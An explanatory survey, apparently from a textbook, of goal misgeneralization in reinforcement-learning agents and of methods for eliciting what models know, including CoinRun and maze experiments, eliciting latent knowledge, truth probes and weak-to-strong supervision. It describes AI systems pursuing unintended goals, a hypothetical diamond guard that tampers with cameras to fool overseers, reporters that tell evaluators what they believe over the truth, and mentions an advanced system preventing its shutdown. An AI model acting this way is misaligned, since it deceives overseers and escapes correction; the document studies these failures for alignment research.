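The networks discussed so far mostly label pictures or sentences. *Reinforcement learning* trains an agent to act. The agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward for some outcomes, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The agent's *policy*, here a neural network, is the rule that turns each observation into a probability for every possible action.

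In an unfamiliar environment, a policy may stop doing anything useful, which is called a *capability failure*. It may instead keep acting skilfully but pursue something other than what earned reward in training, which is called *goal misgeneralization*. "Goal" here describes the policy's behaviour, and whether the network represents the intended goal internally is a separate question.

### Definitions of the two failures

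*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates goal misgeneralization with an imaginary agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes. Every door in training is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might navigate just as well as before, but to the red objects. The paper is mainly about networks that search among possible actions using an objective stored inside them. It distinguishes this stored objective from the *behavioral objective*, which is what the system's behaviour appears to optimize.

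*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note that grew out of the same project, proposed measuring robustness on two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the intended objective. On this view, more robust capabilities are not always an improvement, because a competent agent with the wrong objective may do more harm than a confused one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a biased model of the reward and pursues the wrong goal more effectively as its model of the world improves. Mikulik acknowledged that there was no obvious way to measure either axis.

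Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offered a formal test. Let τ be a record of what the agent did. They compare two probabilities:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over fixed rules d

A "device" is a fixed rule that responds to each observation without pursuing a goal. The weights η represent how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agent is on average larger than p_device.

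They tried the test on a small grid, using paths built to show each kind of behaviour. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route, the probability was 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for their video games they judged the behaviour by watching and counting.

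In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) added the requirement that the system be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if getting it to perform the task well takes only a little tuning, such as brief further training, compared with learning the task from scratch. An agent that had never learned to detect doors could meet Langosco and colleagues' definition but might not meet this one. Neither definition requires the network to contain a representation of any goal.

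Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, which it could learn by following an expert. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still moved around obstacles as well as before but pursued the wrong goal. It kept following the partner, even though it could observe the penalty for each mistake.

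### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and other hazards to reach a coin. The computer generates each level at random, so memorizing a sequence of moves doesn't work. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agents earned reward only by collecting it.

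When the coin was then moved to random accessible places, the agents still dodged obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ran past the coin. Throughout training, moving right had earned the same reward as collecting the coin, and it appears to be easier to learn.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them. A simple script that only ran or jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%, because the coin was often in its path. The agent's lead of 3.6 percentage points may come from its skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The agent missed the coin in about 41% of levels, but not all of those failures show goal misgeneralization, because in some the agent died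 or got stuck.

Agents can collect the coin by accident, so it is difficult to tell whether the coin influences them at all. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible, and found that their agents missed it somewhat less often. Shah and colleagues used a different training method and a network with memory, and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the reward. The coin's influence therefore seems weak or absent, and may depend on the network.

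When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the rate of goal misgeneralization fell to roughly a third, and randomizing it in more levels reduced the rate further. Shah and colleagues found that agents learned to collect the coin wherever it was, even when they had trained with it only in the rightmost 20% of the level.

Langosco and colleagues also asked what the agent was pursuing instead of the coin. Its behaviour so far fit both "move right" and "go to the end wall", so they made the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

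### Keys, chests and redundant questions

In Keys and Chests, another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the wrong goal did not match the reward perfectly during training, as it had in CoinRun. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting them was nearly always worthwhile. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which show how many keys it is carrying.

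Shah and colleagues' language-model example involves no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknown variables and showed the computer requesting their values before answering. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it still tended to generate a question first. For 6 + 2, it generated "What's 6?" and, after the reply, gave the correct answer, 8.

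The model still did the arithmetic correctly, and its behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering. The instructions said to give the value once all variables were known, but every example had at least one unknown. The examples were in the prompt, so they didn't change the model's weights. This case therefore shows how a model extrapolates from a prompt rather than what it learned in training.

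### Does the CoinRun agent represent the coin?

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, examined the internals of a CoinRun agent before anyone had reported that such agents ignore a moved coin. Like the networks of Langosco and colleagues' agents, the agent's network has two outputs. The policy chooses actions, and the *critic* estimates future reward, which in CoinRun is close to the probability of finishing the level. Training uses the critic to judge the actions.

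Hilton and colleagues divided each of the critic's estimates among the activations of a hidden layer, according to how much each activation raised or lowered it. They then grouped activations that tended to contribute together. In the third of five convolutional layers, some groups corresponded to recognizable objects, including buzzsaws, enemies and coins. Coins usually raised the estimate. In one case, a yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall activated the coin group, and the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step.

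They also tested some of these groups by editing the network. They changed the next layer's weights so that it ignored the direction for buzzsaws, using the same kind of projection that researchers use to remove a spurious feature from a classifier. The agent then lost 12.8% of levels to buzzsaws, up from 0.4%, while losses to other hazards hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent lost 32.2% of levels to them. This suggests that the network used the buzzsaw direction but also had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

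Hilton and colleagues report no such edit for coins. The evidence about coins concerns the critic's estimate, and it is ambiguous because a coin and a long wall appear together at the end of every level. They point out that a network could raise its estimate by 2 points there by adding 1 for each object, or by adding 3 for the coin and subtracting 1 for the wall. These two methods would give similar results in training but very different results once the coin moved.

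Langosco and colleagues separated the effect of the coin from that of the end of the level for their own agent. Across 950 images with and without a coin, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no detectable difference anywhere. They also ran Hilton and colleagues' published network on levels with the coin moved, and it too ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. When they looked for groups of activations in those levels, the groups that responded to coins also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. The network may have learned to detect a coin beside the end wall instead of coins in general. However, the new levels came from a slightly different version of the game, and that difference alone could have changed the groups.

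*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) provides evidence about the layers near the end of the network. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues wanted a misgeneralizing CoinRun agent to ask an expert for help when the coin was in an unfamiliar place. To see how well this could work, they trained a new policy on the test levels to decide at each step whether the agent or the expert should act. One version of this policy saw the raw image, and the other saw only the frozen output of the agent's second-to-last layer. The table shows how often each version called on the expert.

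| Input to the new policy | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw picture | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's second-to-last layer | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The version that received the raw picture called on the expert when a coin appeared. The other version tended to call on the expert near ledges, wherever the coin was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

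The experiment resembles last-layer retraining, but it is a weaker test of whether the network lacks a coin feature. Many of the coins were on ledges, so asking for help at ledges worked well, and training did little to make the new policy use a faint coin signal. Training a linear decoder to detect whether a coin is present would be a more direct test. The result is also compatible with Hilton and colleagues' finding if the middle layers detect the coin and later layers discard the signal.

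### A maze agent that does represent the cheese

The evidence is clearer for a maze game in which a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. When Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top-right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Going to the corner did not always lead this agent to the cheese, so learning what cheese looks like could help it earn the reward.

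Mini and colleagues collected about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at some point. The agent reached the cheese in 71% of them. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close to the point where the routes separate, even after the researchers accounted for path length. Three measures of distance predicted the outcome in 82% of mazes. The researchers describe the agent as having several goals, with its surroundings determining which one it pursues.

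About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels and found 11 that were active at the location of the cheese. To test whether the network uses them, they replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze and checked whether the most likely move changed at the point where the routes separate. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

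They also redirected the agent without further training. Setting a single activation in one channel to a large positive value often made the agent go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move along the direct path to the target. In small mazes without cheese, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself was more effective than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The agent was hard to direct to places far from its usual route to the corner.

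These experiments show that the network encodes where the cheese is, and that changing this encoding changes where the agent goes. So when the agent heads for the corner instead, it is probably not because it cannot detect the cheese.

Mini and colleagues calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the agent's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, and the agent often behaved as if the cheese were not there. But adding it had no effect, so strengthening the cheese signal did not solve the problem. The network may therefore combine the signals for the two destinations in a more complicated way than adding them up. It is also unclear whether the 11 channels represent a goal or just the position of an object that later layers treat as a goal.

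In training, the CoinRun agent could earn every reward without detecting a coin, whereas the maze agent had to find the cheese within its 25 squares. This contrast suggests that whether a misgeneralizing agent represents the intended goal depends on whether that goal helped it earn reward in training. But the networks and methods also differ, and two games are not enough to establish this.

### Decoding and steering in newer systems

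More recent studies have found decodable plans and subgoals in agents that were not misgeneralizing. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used linear classifiers to decode where an agent would move and where it would push boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a six-layer transformer learned to predict goal-directed behaviour without subgoal labels. The accuracy of linear decoders for the current subgoal rose from 30% to about 50% near the middle of the network and, after long training, fell again near the output.

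Steering a larger system by editing its activations can be harder than it was in the maze. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports an attempt to make a robot approach either red or yellow chips by adding directions associated with each colour to the model's activations. Over 10 trials per condition, the robot did not consistently move toward the intended colour, and the results overlapped with those for random directions. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better, so the robot could distinguish the colours well enough to act on them, but the experiment did not identify an effective place to intervene.

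### Retraining and preventing goal misgeneralization

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct their CoinRun agent with very little new information. The agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, and received no reward. Their algorithm compared images from these levels with those from training and proposed two possible rewards, which corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person chose one, and the agent trained on it for another 100,000 steps.

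| Agent | Levels in which it collected the moved coin |
|---|---|
| Script that only moves right | 55.5% |
| Original agent | 59.1% |
| Retrained on the average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| Retrained on the reward the person chose | 71.7% |

The extra training took only 1/2,000 as many steps as the original. By Shah and colleagues' definition, such a quick improvement is some evidence that the agent already had much of the necessary capability. But the agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the paper gives no result for a new agent trained for the same short time. The improvement also does not show that the original network represented the coin, because the algorithm inferred the new reward from images. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard to check.

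An agent retrained on a new goal may keep the old one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained copies of them to find a different object. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that had not appeared in training, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

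The choices were largely consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(score_B − score_A))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the rest. Agents still valued the features of their first goal after the second stage of training, even if the second goal did not include them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent developed a much weaker preference for the second goal's other feature. For example, an agent trained to find red diamonds and then red crosses would learn less about crosses, because going for red already worked. Brown and Young compare this with the way dominant features suppress others in classifiers. They measured only behaviour, so the scores do not show how the networks represent these preferences.

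It is still hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. These agents usually followed shape rather than colour. But an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses why a few exceptions in training may not be enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. If the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and the intended and wrong goals call for different behaviour in 1% of training levels, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 of average reward. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore produce this agent. The argument shows only that goal misgeneralization is possible, so it does not conflict with the large improvement that Langosco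 and colleagues saw when the coin was placed randomly in 2% of training levels.

The remedy is to train on the levels where the agent does worst relative to what is achievable. *Regret* is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the agent's own:

regret = max V(π′, level) − V(π, level), with the maximum taken over all policies π′

V is the expected reward, and π is the agent's policy. An adversary selects the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains to reduce that regret. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary selects levels where the cheese is away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best reward on any mixture of the available levels.

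In grid-maze experiments, existing methods of this kind misgeneralized less than ordinary training on random levels, but still did so in some cases. The guarantee also requires that training can include levels where the two goals conflict and that the reward is correct on those levels. If the adversary can only choose levels with the cheese in the corner, it cannot reveal that the agent is ignoring the cheese.

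## Is a feature-use failure like a goal failure?

A classifier that relies on the background may still represent the bird, and an agent that runs past the coin may still jump over every obstacle. Both systems have something they need for the intended task, but the wrong cue determines what they do. A feature-learning failure is more like a capability failure, because the system lacks something it needs.

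| | Feature-use failure | Goal misgeneralization | Feature-learning failure | Capability failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What remains intact | The core feature in the representation | Skills such as navigation | Often only the spurious feature | Little that works in the new setting |
| What goes wrong | The last layer gives the core feature too little weight | The skills serve an unintended goal | The extractor does not supply the core feature in usable form | The agent gets stuck or acts aimlessly |
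| Which data reveal it | Examples where the features disagree, if a new last layer succeeds on them | Settings where the two goals call for different actions, if the agent still acts skilfully | Examples where the features disagree, if a new last layer also fails | Settings where the agent achieves no goal at all |
| What repairs it | A new last layer fitted to balanced data | Training where the two goals conflict | Changes to earlier layers | Longer or more varied training |

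Langosco and colleagues drew part of this comparison when they observed that goal misgeneralization resembles a classifier's use of unreliable features. In both cases, the model performs well in training and fails elsewhere. They also warned that capability failures are hard to distinguish from goal failures in supervised learning. The distinction is clearer in reinforcement learning, because capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment responds to actions, and the goal roughly corresponds to the reward.

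Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system, so their definition could cover a classifier. It starts from two settings of a network's weights that score equally well in training but behave differently in a new situation. Their test of capability, whether a little tuning is enough to make the system do the task, also resembles last-layer retraining. But neither paper compares goal misgeneralization with feature-use failure, so that comparison is an inference.

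A feature-use failure is only partly like a goal failure, because the classifier retains the core feature, while the agent retains a skill that could serve many goals. The maze agent encoded the position of the cheese, so its failure is close to a feature-use failure. The CoinRun agent may never have learned to detect the coin in general. If so, its behaviour showed a goal failure, but its network had a feature-learning failure.

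### Selecting instead of teaching

If a system already represents the intended concept, a small amount of well-chosen data may be enough to redirect it. About 500 balanced pictures did this for the Waterbirds classifier. Overseers of such a system would only have to indicate which of its concepts should guide its behaviour, which takes less information than teaching the concept.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) base their hopes for supervising very capable models on this idea. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have a good representation of whether the code does what the user asked. A supervisor who could not write or fully check the code might still be able to get the model to use that representation.

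The argument depends on whether the system has already learned the concept. If it hasn't, a few examples will not teach it, and the system may fit them using another shortcut.

### An agent has no last layer for its goal

Retraining a classifier's last layer can change which feature determines its prediction. A policy network usually ends in a linear layer too, but that layer scores actions such as "left" and "jump". Suppose the representation contains the position of the cheese and the layout of the maze. The first step toward the cheese depends on the whole route, which a weighted sum of these features generally can't compute. Fitting a new last layer will therefore fail unless earlier layers have computed the route, even though the network represents the cheese's position.

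This is more a limit on the repair procedure than on the distinction. Classifiers also sometimes need changes in earlier layers, and changing a single activation was often enough to send the maze agent somewhere else. Some designs even keep the goal in a separate component, such as the reward model of the planner in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. Replacing only that model would be much like replacing a classifier's last layer.

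But success after retraining is harder to interpret for an agent without such a division, because changing all the weights gives the network more opportunity to learn the missing concept from the new data. A useful control would be to train a fresh agent on the same data, or one with the same skills but no earlier exposure to the intended goal. If these agents needed far more examples, that would suggest the original agent already had part of what it needed.

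### Decodable information that does not guide behaviour

A decoder may find a concept that the network does not use to choose its actions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) deliberately created this situation by fine-tuning language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes usually still recovered the correct answer, especially in the middle layers, so the information had survived the fine-tuning even though it did not determine the output.

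A probe may also succeed for a reason that has little to do with the model being probed. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) used probes on hidden states to predict which questions a language model would fail to answer. The probes reached an AUC of 0.58 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. The average failure rate of five other models on the same question was a much better predictor, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93. The probes could therefore have detected that a question was hard for models in general, without detecting anything specific to what this model knew.

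One reply is to test the concept by changing it, as Mini and colleagues did with the channels that encode the cheese. Another is that a concept can be useful before it guides planning, because further training could connect it to the choice of actions. That should take less data than learning both the concept and the connection. But the connection may not be easy to make. Strengthening the cheese signal in the maze agent, for example, had no effect.

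### Skill can make the failure worse

Worst-group accuracy counts every mistake equally, so a gull labelled as a landbird is one error whether the network ignored the bird or never learned to recognize it. But an agent's mistakes can differ greatly in their consequences. Shah and colleagues' agent accumulated a large negative reward by following a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, while an agent that did nothing or acted at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

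Langosco and colleagues add that a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one mainly causes accidents. In a classifier, a surviving core feature makes repair easier. Surviving skills also make an agent easier to repair, but they increase the damage it can do before anyone repairs it.

A better measure could account for this by giving more weight to more harmful mistakes. For agents, regret already does so in part. But no measure helps if the failure first appears in use and is irreversible. Langosco and colleagues note that a highly advanced system with the wrong goal might prevent its operators from shutting it down, in which case easy retraining would be of little use.

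### Examples that people cannot label

Retraining needs correctly labeled examples in which the intended and spurious cues disagree. These are sometimes easy to produce. In a grid game that Shah and colleagues designed, the agent earned reward for apples and could pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters. Agents trained on 100-step games encountered periods without monsters and learned to go for the apples.

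The problem is much harder when people cannot tell which examples are exceptions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, but the resulting video would look normal. The predictor could hardly predict that video correctly without representing the tampering in some way.

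The proposed solution is to train a *reporter*, an additional output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on simple cases where they are confident of the answer. But at least two reporters would do equally well on those cases:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal information about the diamond into an answer.
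- The *human simulator* calculates what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

A model that reports the truth and a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, differ only when the person would be wrong. In the terms used for classifiers, the truth is the core feature and human judgment is the spurious one, with a correlation strength of 100%. A balanced set would need correctly labeled cases that people get wrong. If the training labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better than the truthful model does.

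Ordinary training might not produce the human simulator, but Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they tested proposals by looking for counterexamples. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A direct translator distinguishes situations that look the same on camera, so its answers should vary more than a human simulator's. However, a reporter could also earn this reward by answering at random.

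Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of the worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an agent as honest if it gives the answer that is most probable according to its own model of the world. Suppose an evaluator rewards answers it believes to be true, and is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. A training method that does not favor any of the agents that perform optimally in training may then produce one that predicts the evaluator's judgment instead of an honest one. If the evaluator instead makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions will imitate the evaluator.

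The proof uses a more general result about goal misgeneralization. When two objectives have the same optimal behaviour throughout training, rewarding one may produce an agent that pursues the other. This is the clearest formal link between goal misgeneralization and the problem of getting a system to report information it already has.

The theorem shows that the bad outcome is possible, not that it is likely. Real training is biased towards some features, such as those that are easy to learn or that pretraining has already supplied, and these biases could favour either reporter. The theorem also concerns feedback based on behaviour alone, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using information from inside the network as well. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead varies the quality of oversight during training and tells the model which level applies, so that users can later ask for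 the behaviour an ideal evaluator would reward. This requires the model to extrapolate correctly beyond the best oversight it saw in training.

### Finding true answers without labels

If nobody can label the difficult cases, perhaps truth has a structure that a search can find by itself. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), works as follows:

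1. Write each yes–no question twice, once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No", and record the model's activations for both versions.
2. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and do the same for the "No" versions. This removes most of the difference between the two words themselves.
3. Fit a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimizing the average of

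(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from meeting this condition by always outputting 0.5. The loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true", so Burns, Ye and colleagues scored the probe using the side that gave the higher accuracy.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias toward one option. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS missed much of the available information. Starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This pattern resembles a feature-use failure, since the correct answers could still be decoded when the outputs became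 worse.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) then showed that the loss does not single out truth. If h is any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero for every question.

Their experiments confirmed that this matters in practice. They gave a 70-billion-parameter model film reviews and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then classified the reviews with only about 50% accuracy. The other two methods and many runs of CCS instead did well at separating the prompts by which word had been added. When the prompt stated whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, the methods found Alice's opinion. A plot of the activations still showed a less prominent division between positive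 and negative reviews. The methods had thus failed to pick out information that was present, much as a skewed last layer can fail to use information about the bird.

Later work has not solved this problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to reduce the influence of prominent features by grouping similar activations and normalizing each group separately. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a broader range of methods on Llama 3.1 models, including probes trained on easy questions with labels. They created three difficulties:

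- Another feature was more prominent than truth. On public statements, most methods followed political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.
- The training data were unbalanced. In one test, 99% or all of the computer commands were safe, and the method had to detect malicious ones.
- Some questions had no definite answer. The methods should have been confident about mathematics but not about political values.

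No method was reliable on any of the three. Combining several unsupervised probes or adding easy labelled questions to the search helped only partly.

A different unsupervised method searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) applied it to guessing the gender of blog authors, which pretrained models do much better than people. The method brought out more of this ability than weak human labels did. But when the hidden rule was to prefer poems that mention the sun, it did no better than chance. The models could surely detect the word "sun", but the method had no information showing that this was the intended criterion.

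It is also unclear whether language models have one general direction for truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses a small model to explain why one might develop. If the facts in a text tend to be all true or all unreliable, a network that detects a false one should be less confident about the next. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found a consistent direction in more capable models, and its probes generalized reasonably well. But *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for different tasks had little in common and did not transfer reliably.

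The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer onward. But from layers 4 to 10, they got nearly every negated statement wrong. They had probably learned to detect whether the things named in a sentence belong together, regardless of the word "not". Probes from the middle layers handled negation much better.

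### Weak supervisors and strong models

Another option is to accept imperfect labels and hope that the model learns what they were meant to convey. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned large language models on labels from much smaller ones, with the small model in the role of a human supervisor. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

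The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after fine-tuning on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

The students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language benchmarks, with the smallest supervisor, the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap. This rose to nearly 80% with an extra loss term that made the student more confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. In predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, ordinary fine-tuning recovered only about 10%.

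One experiment by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues closely resembles DFR. A linear classifier fitted with correct labels to the pretrained model's final activations averaged 72% accuracy, and fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning the model on *weak* labels first and then fitting the linear classifier with correct ones gave 78%, so training on flawed labels had made the intended concept easier to decode. They compare this with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that a model can learn a good representation even when biased training makes its output biased. The experiment helps diagnose the problem but does not yet fix it, because the last step uses correct labels that a weak supervisor would not have.

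These results may be too optimistic about more capable systems. The large models had not learned to imitate small ones, whereas future models will probably be good at predicting human judgments, including mistaken ones. Many of the tasks had also probably appeared in some form in the pretraining data. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how weak labels can bring out a feature from pretraining while the model keeps its others. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that a poor supervisor limits the student, and that too much training on the supervisor's labels makes the student copy its errors.

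Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied the question on Waterbirds and similar datasets. They froze the feature extractors of pretrained image networks and fitted only new last layers. They trained the weaker network on labelled pictures, then used it to label new pictures for training the stronger one.

In their linear theory, let a be the minority groups' share of the supervisor's training data, b their share of the student's data, and t their share of the test data. If the two networks represent the spurious feature in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data, the errors due to the spurious correlation are

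supervisor: k(t − a)²

student: k(b − a)²

where k is the same constant in both. With a = 0.05 and a balanced test set, t = 0.5, the supervisor's error is 0.2025k. A student trained on equally skewed pictures has an error of zero. On balanced pictures its error is also 0.2025k, so its advantage disappears. The supervisor labels most accurately on data like its own, and balancing the student's data adds more of the examples that the supervisor labels badly.

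The experimental results matched this. When the supervisor had trained on skewed data, students gained less from balanced pictures than from skewed ones. DFR works because it balances the groups, but balancing can be counterproductive if the labels come from a supervisor that relies on the shortcut.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues train the student a second time on the examples it is most confident about, with a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with the labels less. The method requires no group labels. It improved average accuracy for 67 of the 70 combinations of networks, datasets and group shares, and it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by an average of 21% relative to the ordinary procedure.
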